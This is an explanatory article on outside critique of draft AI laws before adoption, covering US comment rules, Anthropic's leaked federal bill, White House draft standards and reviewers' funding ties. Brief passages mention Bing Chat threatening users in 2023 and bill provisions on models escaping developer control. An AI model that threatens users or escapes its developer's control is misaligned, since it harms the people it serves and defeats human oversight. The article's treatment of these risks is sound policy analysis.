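# Outside Review of Proposed AI Laws and Governance Designs Before Adoption

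## What outside review is and where it fits in making a rule

Outside review of an AI law is critique of a draft, before adoption, by people who neither wrote it nor decide whether to adopt it. The draft can be a bill, an agency regulation, an industry code or a scholar's design for a new institution. The drafter is whoever controls its wording. Adoption is when the text takes legal or institutional effect. After that, critics have to argue for amendment or repeal, which is usually harder than changing a draft.

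California offers a fairly pure example of outside review. In March 2025, a working group of experts advising the state on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) put a draft report online with a feedback form. The group received more than 60 submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the criticism without naming the critics and explains how the group used it, which is more than most lawmaking procedures guarantee critics.

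### What the drafts contain

A licensing regime forbids developing or releasing certain AI models without official permission. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), classes licensing as a preventive tool. Preventive tools suit irreversible harms, but the drafter has to predict the harm and may write the rule too broadly. A government can also create something like licensing without passing a licensing law. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop the AI company Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing regime.

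Compute governance regulates AI through the chips and computing power that developers need to build and run it. It is attractive because few firms make advanced chips, so governments can intervene at chokepoints in the supply chain. US export controls are the working example. From 2022, the US government's default was to refuse licences to sell high-end AI chips to China. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications for some of those chips case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

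A compute threshold attaches extra duties to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois all draw the line at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. (FPF is the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.)

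Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. It can suddenly make a state-level review moot. Congress considered broad preemption in 2025, when a budget package included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to FPF.

An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body that checks a developer's safety practices under a public scheme. On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year. It is the first state mandate of its kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law has no system for licensing the auditors. Connecticut's legislature chose a voluntary pilot programme instead, according to Fathom, a group that promotes the IVO model.

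### Lobbying, impact assessments and later evaluation

Lobbyists also ask drafters to change texts before adoption. The usual distinction is that a lobbyist works for an outcome on someone's behalf, often through private access, while a reviewer examines whether the text will do what its drafter intends. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a related distinction from science policy, between an "issue advocate", who brings evidence that narrows the choice towards a favoured policy, and an "honest broker", whose evidence widens it. The paper analyses 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI dockets (a docket is an agency's public file on one proposed rule or request for information). For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research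 and more law.

That finding describes groups, so it can't be used to classify individual comments. A company that objects to a reporting deadline because its engineers cannot meet it is lobbying, but it may also be correct. Bullock's essay is similar. He says openly that he works on AI safety and wants Congress to pass a stronger version of the federal bill he discusses, but he also points out that the bill's auditing section doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate. Anyone can check that against the text without sharing his politics. The most useful test of whether a self-interested comment counts as review is probably whether the drafter can verify the point without trusting the person who made it.

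An impact assessment is the drafter's own written estimate of a proposal's effects and alternatives. It may be careful, but the drafter picks the alternatives and the assumptions. The distinction from outside review is less clear when drafters bring outsiders into their own process. The California group, for example, had external experts look at its text before the public saw it.

Outside review happens before a rule is adopted, and evaluation of what the rule did happens afterward. Statutes leave much of their detail to agencies, however, so reviewers who are too late to influence a law may still be able to influence the rules under it. In September 2026, Rob Reich of Stanford and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley sent California's technology department recommendations on carrying out the state's frontier AI transparency law. The legislature had already finished the statute, but the paper was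 still outside review of the choices left to the department.

### Who holds the pen and who must answer critics

A scholarly proposal is the least constrained stage of making a rule. The author controls the text, doesn't have to answer critics, and can easily abandon the whole design because no coalition depends on it yet. Critics can address an idea at this stage before anyone turns it into statutory language. The Stanford HAI brief did this for licensing in 2023, shortly after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license advanced AI. The brief argued that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, and that these would take months if not years to establish.

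A model bill is a text or framework that an organisation writes for legislators in several places to introduce. The organisation controls the wording until a sponsor takes the bill up. After that, each sponsor has a separate copy to edit. Nobody has to answer critics. Early review is useful because any mistakes in the bill can be copied into law in several places. Mistakes can also spread without a model bill. Bullock observes that parts of the main federal proposal repeat California's SB 53 almost word for word, and that the matching provisions in New York and Illinois are substantially the same. If California's reviewers had missed a defect in those provisions, it would now be in three statutes and a federal draft.

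A discussion draft is bill text that its sponsors publish or circulate for comment before formally introducing it, while keeping control of the wording. The Great American AI Act, a proposed federal framework, appeared in this form in June 2026. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) gives the purpose as seeking feedback from stakeholders, experts and the public. Inviting comments creates an expectation that the sponsors will respond in some way, but they have no legal duty to do so.

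After a bill is introduced, committees largely control its text, and their members can rewrite it or let it die. California's SB 1047, a 2024 frontier AI bill, changed in committee before the governor vetoed it. Virginia's SB 384 changed substantially between introduction and passage. LegiList's *SB 384* (2026), a bill tracker's entry, describes a framework under which organisations could apply for a licence to act as IVOs. The act that passed, which the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) reproduces, creates no licences. It directs a legislative commission to study whether an IVO framework is feasible, what it would cost and whether the risks involved are measurable. The commission must consider licensing only if it favours a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

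Fathom (2026) welcomed the act as the first state legislation to advance its framework, and noted the votes of 84–14 and 40–0. A critic of IVO licensing could call the same act a victory. The statute doesn't include a reason for the change, and legislators have no general duty to give one. The change may have come from critics' arguments or from a lack of money.

Federal agencies work under firmer rules. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out notice and comment, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, describes the usual sequence:

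1. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register with its legal authority and either the proposed terms or a description of the issues.
2. Anyone may submit written "data, views, or arguments". The statute sets no minimum comment period, though courts ask whether the opportunity was adequate.
3. The agency considers the relevant material and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

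The agency controls the rule's text throughout, but it must answer "significant" comments. The Act's text requires only that agencies consider comments, and *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces where the duty to answer them came from. For decades judges enforced it indirectly, treating a failure to answer an important objection as a sign that a rule was arbitrary. The Supreme Court first described it as a procedural duty under the Act in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Levin thinks the duty makes decisions more careful and helps the public trust them. He also relays a more skeptical argument from the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, that officials pay most attention to industry and other experienced participants, and may care about ordinary citizens' views mainly because a court could strike down the rule over an unanswered comment.

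In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on the rules of 44 federal agencies and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies. They could link about 18 per cent of comments to a reply. Mass campaigns lower that figure. When the researchers grouped near-identical comments, the share of groups with a reply ranged from about 27 to 87 per cent, depending on the agency. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent.

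An agency can reply to a comment without revising the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. The duty to respond therefore entitles a reviewer only to a written reason for refusal, which legislatures don't offer.

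Important parts of AI policy are exempt even from this duty. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign-affairs functions, and it lets an agency skip advance comment for "good cause". Chip controls also have their own exemption under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, invoked that act in a 2026 rule to dispense with notice, public participation and a delayed effective date. The Bureau sometimes takes comments afterwards. In January 2025 it issued sweeping controls on AI chips as an interim final rule, which has legal force from the start but can be revised later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gives 15 May as both the deadline for comments and the date when most of the requirements began to bind exporters.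 Comments on such a rule don't strictly fit the definition of outside review, because the rule has already been adopted. The Bureau later declined to enforce the January 2025 rule, but the law firm Pillsbury warned companies that it remained legally in effect.

In the European Union, by contrast, the European Commission drafts and proposes legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt it. The Commission invites public feedback and its guidelines call for it to summarise the responses, but commenters cannot go to court merely because they received no individual reply. Some of the practical detail of the EU's AI Act is in a code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts wrote, taking comments on successive drafts.

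### What a competent review asks

There are far more drafts than outsiders can read closely. The tracking firm MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports that state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 in 2024. The totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. FPF's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only measures likely to affect private developers and deployers directly or indirectly, and found 210, of which 20 had passed.

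Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states in this year's session, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July. On MultiState's figures, roughly one bill in eight became law in 2025, so a group that reviews bills as they are introduced will spend most of its effort on bills that fail. If it waits to see which bills advance, their wording will already be getting harder to change.

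At any stage, a reviewer should first check whether the proposal addresses the harm it names. "AI legislation" covers deepfakes, biased hiring software and catastrophic accidents, and Curl and Rozenshtein recommend identifying the harm, and the actor best placed to prevent it, before choosing a tool. The Stanford HAI brief uses the term "regulatory mismatch" for a rule that fails to reduce the risk it was meant to address. For example, a law could require developers to publish documents about a danger that arises mainly from how customers use the product.

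A separate question is whether anyone can carry out the proposal. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) break proposals into four questions: why govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They then look for the conditions each proposal assumes. Much of the value comes from checking the answers against each other. If a bill assigns model testing to an agency, the reviewer asks whether that agency has people who can test models and whether tests exist that detect the danger in question. Virginia's commission received similar questions after the legislature had dropped the licensing scheme they would have been used to test.

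A rule can also be misused, either by the people it binds or by the people who apply it. Legislative red-teaming means reading a bill as someone who wants to evade or abuse it would. Bullock's example of evasion is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in his view complies with California's transparency law by publishing a safety framework so cursory that readers learn little from it. The order against Fable 5 illustrates the danger of abuse by officials. Whatever the order's merits, officials used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

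Last, a reviewer asks what the proposal would displace. For a preemption clause, the reviewer lists the state laws it would override and compares them with what would replace them. Other losses are easier to overlook. The Stanford HAI brief warns that a new AI super-regulator could duplicate or contradict agencies that already have authority, and that licensing could burden smaller developers, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich companies. These harms may be acceptable if the rule prevents a catastrophe, but drafters need to know about them to make that judgment.

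## Deciding when to open a draft and who may see it

Drafters who want criticism of a text usually circulate it privately, publish it as a discussion draft, or hold a formal comment period. Many texts go through more than one of these.

Circulating a draft privately mainly helps reviewers speak candidly. A company's engineer can admit that a proposed test doesn't work, and a legislator's aide can say which clause would lose votes, without their comments appearing in the press. The drafter can also drop a bad idea without having to reverse a public position. But the drafter hears only from the people they invited, and nobody else can tell what those people asked for.

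A discussion draft quickly brings in a wider range of critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a news report from 4 June on the Great American AI Act, already included a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By the time Bullock published his critique in July, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of the two sponsors, had signalled that it might fix two of the defects he described. Critics of a public draft are probably less frank than private ones, because they are also addressing their own members, customers or donors. Anyone can compare successive versions, but the sponsors don't have to explain the changes.

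A formal comment period adds a duty to respond, at least for US agencies, which must answer significant objections or risk losing the rule in court. It is the strongest option for accountability but probably the weakest for candour, because both sides write knowing that a judge may read their words. It also tends to come late, when the agency already has a text it wants to defend.

### Early and late review

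Before a proposal is drafted, reviewers can argue about its basic design. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Maxine Waters asked the public in July how financial firms use AI and where federal law has gaps. Someone answering that request can propose a licensing regime, a liability rule or no new rules, but can't look for loopholes because there are no clauses to examine.

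Reviewers who have a draft's exact wording can also find problems that they could not find from a summary promising "limited preemption". The June discussion draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock found no existing preemption statute that used the phrase, so he compared it with wording that courts had already interpreted and found it narrower than "relating to" and broader than "expressly regulates". He concluded that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, whatever the law is called. On that reading, the draft would preempt much more than the three state frontier AI laws, including, for example, a Texas law against building systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

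But by then the sponsors had made the deal that produced the bill. Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan accepted it in return for federal oversight of frontier developers. A critic who wanted no preemption was asking the sponsors to give up that deal, while Bullock asked for narrower preemption, which they could grant without starting again.

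Drafters sometimes reopen a bargain late in the process when they need an ally. In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described his part in California's SB 1047 two years earlier. He had believed that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with the sponsor's team and drafted most of the company's letter proposing amendments, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post. Few outside reviewers have that leverage, so most should expect to influence a design only if they see it early.

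Opening a draft for comment twice therefore makes sense. The drafter can first circulate a few pages setting out the main design choices and alternatives, then publish the clauses while there is still time to rewrite them. Publishing only at the end invites detailed comments on a structure the drafter no longer intends to change.

### Anthropic's confidential bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The company had been promoting a public policy framework for months. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, so the company rewrote it as one and gave it to a "small number" of congressional offices.

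The draft would have let the government block a model's release or use, but only under narrow conditions, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out:

- The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent.
- It had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

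To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case there. No other agency or official could have suspended one. Independent evaluators would have checked developers' models and reported any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The developer could have paid its evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Critics found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Bullock, who works on policy at LawAI, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards to meet. He predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made much the same prediction in July about Illinois's auditing law, so an early reader could have pointed out the weakness.

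Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the court procedure he objected to. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not also tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

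Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including better provisions on developers' security and on models that escape containment, though much of the coverage treated the draft as uniformly weak.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Cimino's reply, which gave reasons for the main choices. He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace dangers. The damage thresholds came directly from California law, though he agreed it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that didn't constrain state or federal regulation, so the company had to take concerns about preemption into account.

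Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, thought the workplace comparison weakened Anthropic's case. He pointed out that under the federal workplace safety statute, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has had notice. He wanted the government to take down AI models the same way, with the developer contesting the decision afterwards. The disagreement is about which mistake is worse. A wrongful shutdown hurts a company and its customers, and officials could threaten one for political ends, while a wrongful delay could let a catastrophe happen. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, since the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 four months earlier, but it also stood to gain commercially from a high bar for shutdowns.

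The defence that the draft's thresholds match California's is weaker than it looks. California uses those figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and write about, while Anthropic's draft used them to determine when the government could stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for paperwork may be much too high for an emergency power.

The company promised to revise the preemption wording, which Cimino called "not precise enough". The new text would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. That would partly answer Bullock, because a state could then require what the federal scheme left out. Cimino offered further dialogue on the court procedure but no comparable rewrite.

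All this happened within about four days of publication. Whatever the congressional offices had told Anthropic privately, the company announced a revision only after outsiders had read the text. The draft received outside review in the strict sense only once it leaked, because the people who had read it privately worked for those who would decide whether to adopt the bill.

Secrecy also left the document's status unclear. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that when the story broke, a spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Cimino then called the preemption section "discussion language". In December, Amodei said that the document fell short of a formal bill and that he had never read it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative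 Text* (2026), he said his team had gone beyond its task by assembling a complete text and had made the preemption clause too broad. He added that for a serious legislative push, he would have read every word twice and probably published the draft. These statements may all be honest, but critics in October could not tell whether they were reading a negotiating position or a staff exercise. A cover note could have stated who had approved the text, who had requested it and which parts were still open.

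The private draft also differed in tone from Amodei's public statements. In June he wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The draft required an imminent catastrophe and a successful lawsuit. Outsiders could compare the two only because someone leaked the bill.

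*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed principles for AI legislation. Readers can use these principles to judge Anthropic's aims, but not to tell whether it fixed the preemption clause. Anthropic does not appear to have published revised bill text by early December, so the promise remains difficult to check.

### The White House draft standards

The White House also circulated a draft privately in 2026, but to the companies it would cover. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework of voluntary safety and security standards for new frontier models. On 1 July the Financial Times reported "advanced talks" with the companies. On 27 July The Information reported that the White House had given them the draft framework and they were sending feedback. Lau and colleagues note that no draft was publicly available at the end of July.

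There are reasonable arguments for consulting the companies first. Voluntary standards achieve nothing if developers refuse to follow them, and developers know which tests they can run and how long those tests take. Some details of security testing may also be unsafe to publish. But these reviewers shared an interest in lighter obligations. If they asked the White House to remove a test, they might have done so because it was useless or because it was expensive, and no independent tester could tell which.

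Anthropic's critics at least had clauses to quote, thanks to the leak. Critics of the White House standards had only press reports. The government could have reduced the problem without giving up confidentiality, by showing the same draft to a few independent evaluators and later publishing the version that the companies had received. People who weren't consulted could then have seen what changed, even if they had no say in it. (Who pays such evaluators is a separate difficulty.)

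### Whether review is worth the delay

Every round of criticism takes time, so opponents of a rule have a reason to ask for another. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence.

Casper and colleagues first argue that developers control the information about their systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so outside researchers couldn't study them. Other harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, or have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record encouraged engineers to discount warnings. If the available evidence systematically misses certain risks, a legislature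 that waits for better evidence may wait indefinitely, because nobody has a duty to produce it. Casper and colleagues would therefore start with rules that make developers document, assess and disclose what they are doing. Such rules commit the government to much less than limits on what developers may build would.

They also point out that industries facing regulation over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all called for more research while the harm continued. They ask readers to guess which of several unlabelled quotations concern AI. One comes from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and another from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing an AI bill. The two sound alike, but this shows only that people can abuse a call for evidence, not that the 2024 letter was wrong about the bill.

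The position they criticise is also narrower than its slogan. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls for a high standard of evidence when a policy is "highly committal". Someone who holds that view could support a reporting duty now and still want much more evidence before accepting a licensing regime. Much of the dispute is about which provisions are hard to undo.

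Outside review does not require proof of danger. Calvin needed only the text to notice the one-sided instruction to judges. Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in June and introduced a bill in July, so public criticism need not take years. But review with no closing date can be used to stall a proposal, just as endless demands for more studies can. A drafter can guard against this by announcing the deadline when the draft opens and extending it only for a named defect.

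The best reason to accept some delay is that legislatures are slow to correct their mistakes. LawAI judged before the 2026 midterm elections that polarisation had made federal legislation harder to pass than ever. A bill to amend a flawed statute would face the same Senate filibuster as the original. In June, Amodei argued instead that Congress should start at once because it moves so slowly. Both points are sound, since a slow legislature makes both delays and mistakes more harmful. Bullock adds that waiting also harms people. Without a statute, the executive branch will keep improvising, as it did with Fable 5.

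A draft therefore needs more review the harder it is to correct after adoption. The Great American AI Act would have given federal officials broad power to write and revise detailed rules, including rules for licensing auditors. Anthropic's draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. It also preempted state laws on the same matters, so only Congress could strengthen the scheme. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law which preempts state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Anthropic's draft would have been hard to correct, so it needed more review than most, even though it contained evaluation and reporting duties of the kind Casper and colleagues want adopted quickly. A drafter in that position could split the bill and move the reporting duties first.

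Sunset and review clauses are the usual compromise. A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the provision by a set date but leaves it in force. The June discussion draft limited preemption to three years, which is a sensible use of a sunset because the states recover their powers when preemption lapses. A sunset on incident reporting would be riskier, because a distracted Congress could let the requirement lapse and lose the evidence it provides. The same draft had to renew a 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law that was about to expire.

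Even a three-year limit may be too long. Bullock expected states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, and the draft would have blocked many of them. He also feared that the 2026 framework could last indefinitely despite the time limit. Review clauses have a different weakness because they may not give the reviewer power to act on the findings. If Anthropic's draft had become law with such a clause, and a Commerce official had found in 2028 that the evaluators were approving everything, the official could only have asked Congress to change the statute.

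## Choosing reviewers, paying them and disclosing their interests

Many of the people best able to find faults in an AI bill work for a company it would regulate, or depend on a donor with firm views about the bill. Excluding all of them would leave few competent reviewers. An organiser therefore has to choose reviewers first for the knowledge the draft requires, and then deal with their ties to companies and donors.

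### What a panel has to know

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, tells agencies to decide what to ask reviewers before choosing them. This advice is in its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), issued in December 2004. The bulletin covers scientific documents that agencies publish, not bills, but the same order makes sense for a bill, because an organiser who picks the people first will tend to get the questions those people find interesting. OMB also treats expertise as the most important criterion for choosing reviewers, ahead of independence.

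For an AI law, the questions usually call for five kinds of knowledge:

- Law. A panel without a lawyer would probably have missed how much the June discussion draft's preemption clause might cover, which Bullock worked out from court rulings on similar wording.
- Machine learning. Engineers know which tests exist and what they can detect. Without them, a panel can approve a duty to certify something that nobody knows how to measure.
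- Economics. An economist would ask what stops developers from hiring the most lenient auditor, the weakness Bullock saw in Illinois's law.
- Enforcement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, runs on roughly $10 million a year, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). People who have never run an investigation can easily give such an office more work than it can do.
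- Experience of the harm. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, quote an AI ethics researcher who complained that companies present demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of ethical AI. The researcher thought this captured almost none of the damage. People on the receiving end of a system are more likely to notice when a bill measures the wrong thing.

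One person can cover two of these, but a single profession rarely covers them all. Tran and colleagues found that, in federal comments of the same length, universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. They did not cite reliably more legal sources. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, but about the same amount of research. A panel of professors may therefore know the literature and miss the case law. (Citations are only a rough guide, since an engineer can describe a real problem without a footnote.)

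### Who pays for the criticism

Readers often can't tell from a reviewer's employer who paid for the work. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, states on its website that most of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is one of the largest donors to work on risks from advanced AI. GovAI also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund as funders.

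The table below lists some grants from the first two of these donors. The figures for UCLA and the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* and *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects funders' records. The other figures come from Open Philanthropy and from *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money Open Philanthropy directs.

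| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $4.4 million in four grants, November 2024 to February 2025 | General support and field-building |
| Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $2.8 million, June 2025 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | UCLA School of Law | $1.5 million | Fellows, research and meetings on AI governance |
| Open Philanthropy | MIT | $3.6 million | Research on trends in AI and computing |
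| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | $1.2 million in two grants | AI policy work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | GovAI | $756,000, 2025 | Grant, including matching funds |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Foundation for American Innovation | $189,000, July 2023 | General support |

UCLA and MIT are on this list because universities often employ reviewers whose time someone else pays for, so calling a reviewer "academic" doesn't identify who funds them. Safety donors also fund the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology think tank, so their funding isn't limited to one political camp.

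Companies also pay for critique, sometimes alongside governments. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly sponsored a $20 million research programme on fairness in AI. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together, began with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, the partnership accepts its main corporate funding only as general support, so that no company can pay for a particular piece of work. Companies can still stop giving, and the rule doesn't guarantee the other members any influence. The human rights group Access Now left the partnership, saying it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes.

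Some reviewers have clients as well as donors. LawAI consults for governments, academia and industry. In 2025 it drafted model legislation and reviewed proposed policy for legislatures, and its director advised the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommends LawAI and thinks it could use considerably more money. Someone who asks LawAI to review a bill should know whether it helped write that bill or a rival one, although these ties don't make its legal analysis wrong.

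An advocacy group's position is usually easier to find than its donors. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047 in California, and Neil Chilson of the market-oriented Abundance Institute published a critical review of the bill. An organiser who invites both gets opposing reviews. To learn whether either group has a financial stake, the organiser still has to ask who its main donors are.

### What studies of money and influence have measured

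Abdalla and Abdalla examined how far large technology companies fund the academics who advise governments on AI. They checked the public CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received grants or awards directly from one of the companies at some point. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 out of 33 (58 per cent) had. When they also counted past employment, internships and funding during graduate study, the number in this group rose to 32 out of 33.

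The last figure leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose CVs gave too little information. Including them would put the share between 65 per cent, if none had a tie, and 98 per cent, if all did. For direct funding, the same calculation gives a range of 39 to 71 per cent.

The study's counts also weaken the idea that companies single out ethicists. Of the 83 AI professors whose funding was known, 48 had direct funding from companies, which is again 58 per cent. Companies may simply fund AI researchers in general, including those who write about ethics. The study covered four elite universities, and according to the study, its results don't extend to all academics.

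More importantly, they counted ties but did not test whether the ties changed anyone's conclusions. They argue that repeated contact with companies influences researchers without anyone intending it, which is plausible. But one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described being at a conference with people who were very critical of corporate influence and asking how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A large share had, so a past affiliation evidently doesn't determine what someone will say about the company.

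Better evidence that sponsorship affects results comes from medicine. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) pooled meta-studies published between 1998 and 2023 and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report statistically significant results that favoured the sponsor. In observational studies the odds were 22.4 times as high. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials, possibly because a trial's design leaves the researcher fewer choices. Someone reviewing a bill has many choices, including which clauses to criticise, so funding could matter a good deal there, which is another reason to fix the questions in advance.

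To study industry influence on AI policy, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank employees, advocates and grantmakers who had observed it. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10 and companies' control of information in 9.

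People are more likely to name something that is on a list in front of them, and the researchers did not choose their interviewees at random. The counts therefore show what informed observers worry about, not how often it happens. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The paper's acknowledgements credit "gifts from RAND supporters" for the funding, without naming them. (RAND is the research organisation where the lead author was a fellow.)

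### The charges against industry and against safety donors

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as occurring when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. The worry about reviewers is that lawmakers who know they lack expertise will ask the people who have it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that those people work for dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. The companies also have far more staff available to advise lawmakers. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. A separate team identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles published around large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports overrepresent scandals, so these findings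 are better evidence that companies use a tactic than that it works.

Defenders of industry reply that regulators can't write workable rules without its input, and Wei and colleagues agree that some participation is both inevitable and desirable. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that shut out competitors. That answers the older charge that big firms welcome strict licensing because small firms can't afford it. But only three of the 17 interviews touched on competition, and most interviewees feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. A company with little interest in shutting out competitors may still lobby for weak rules.

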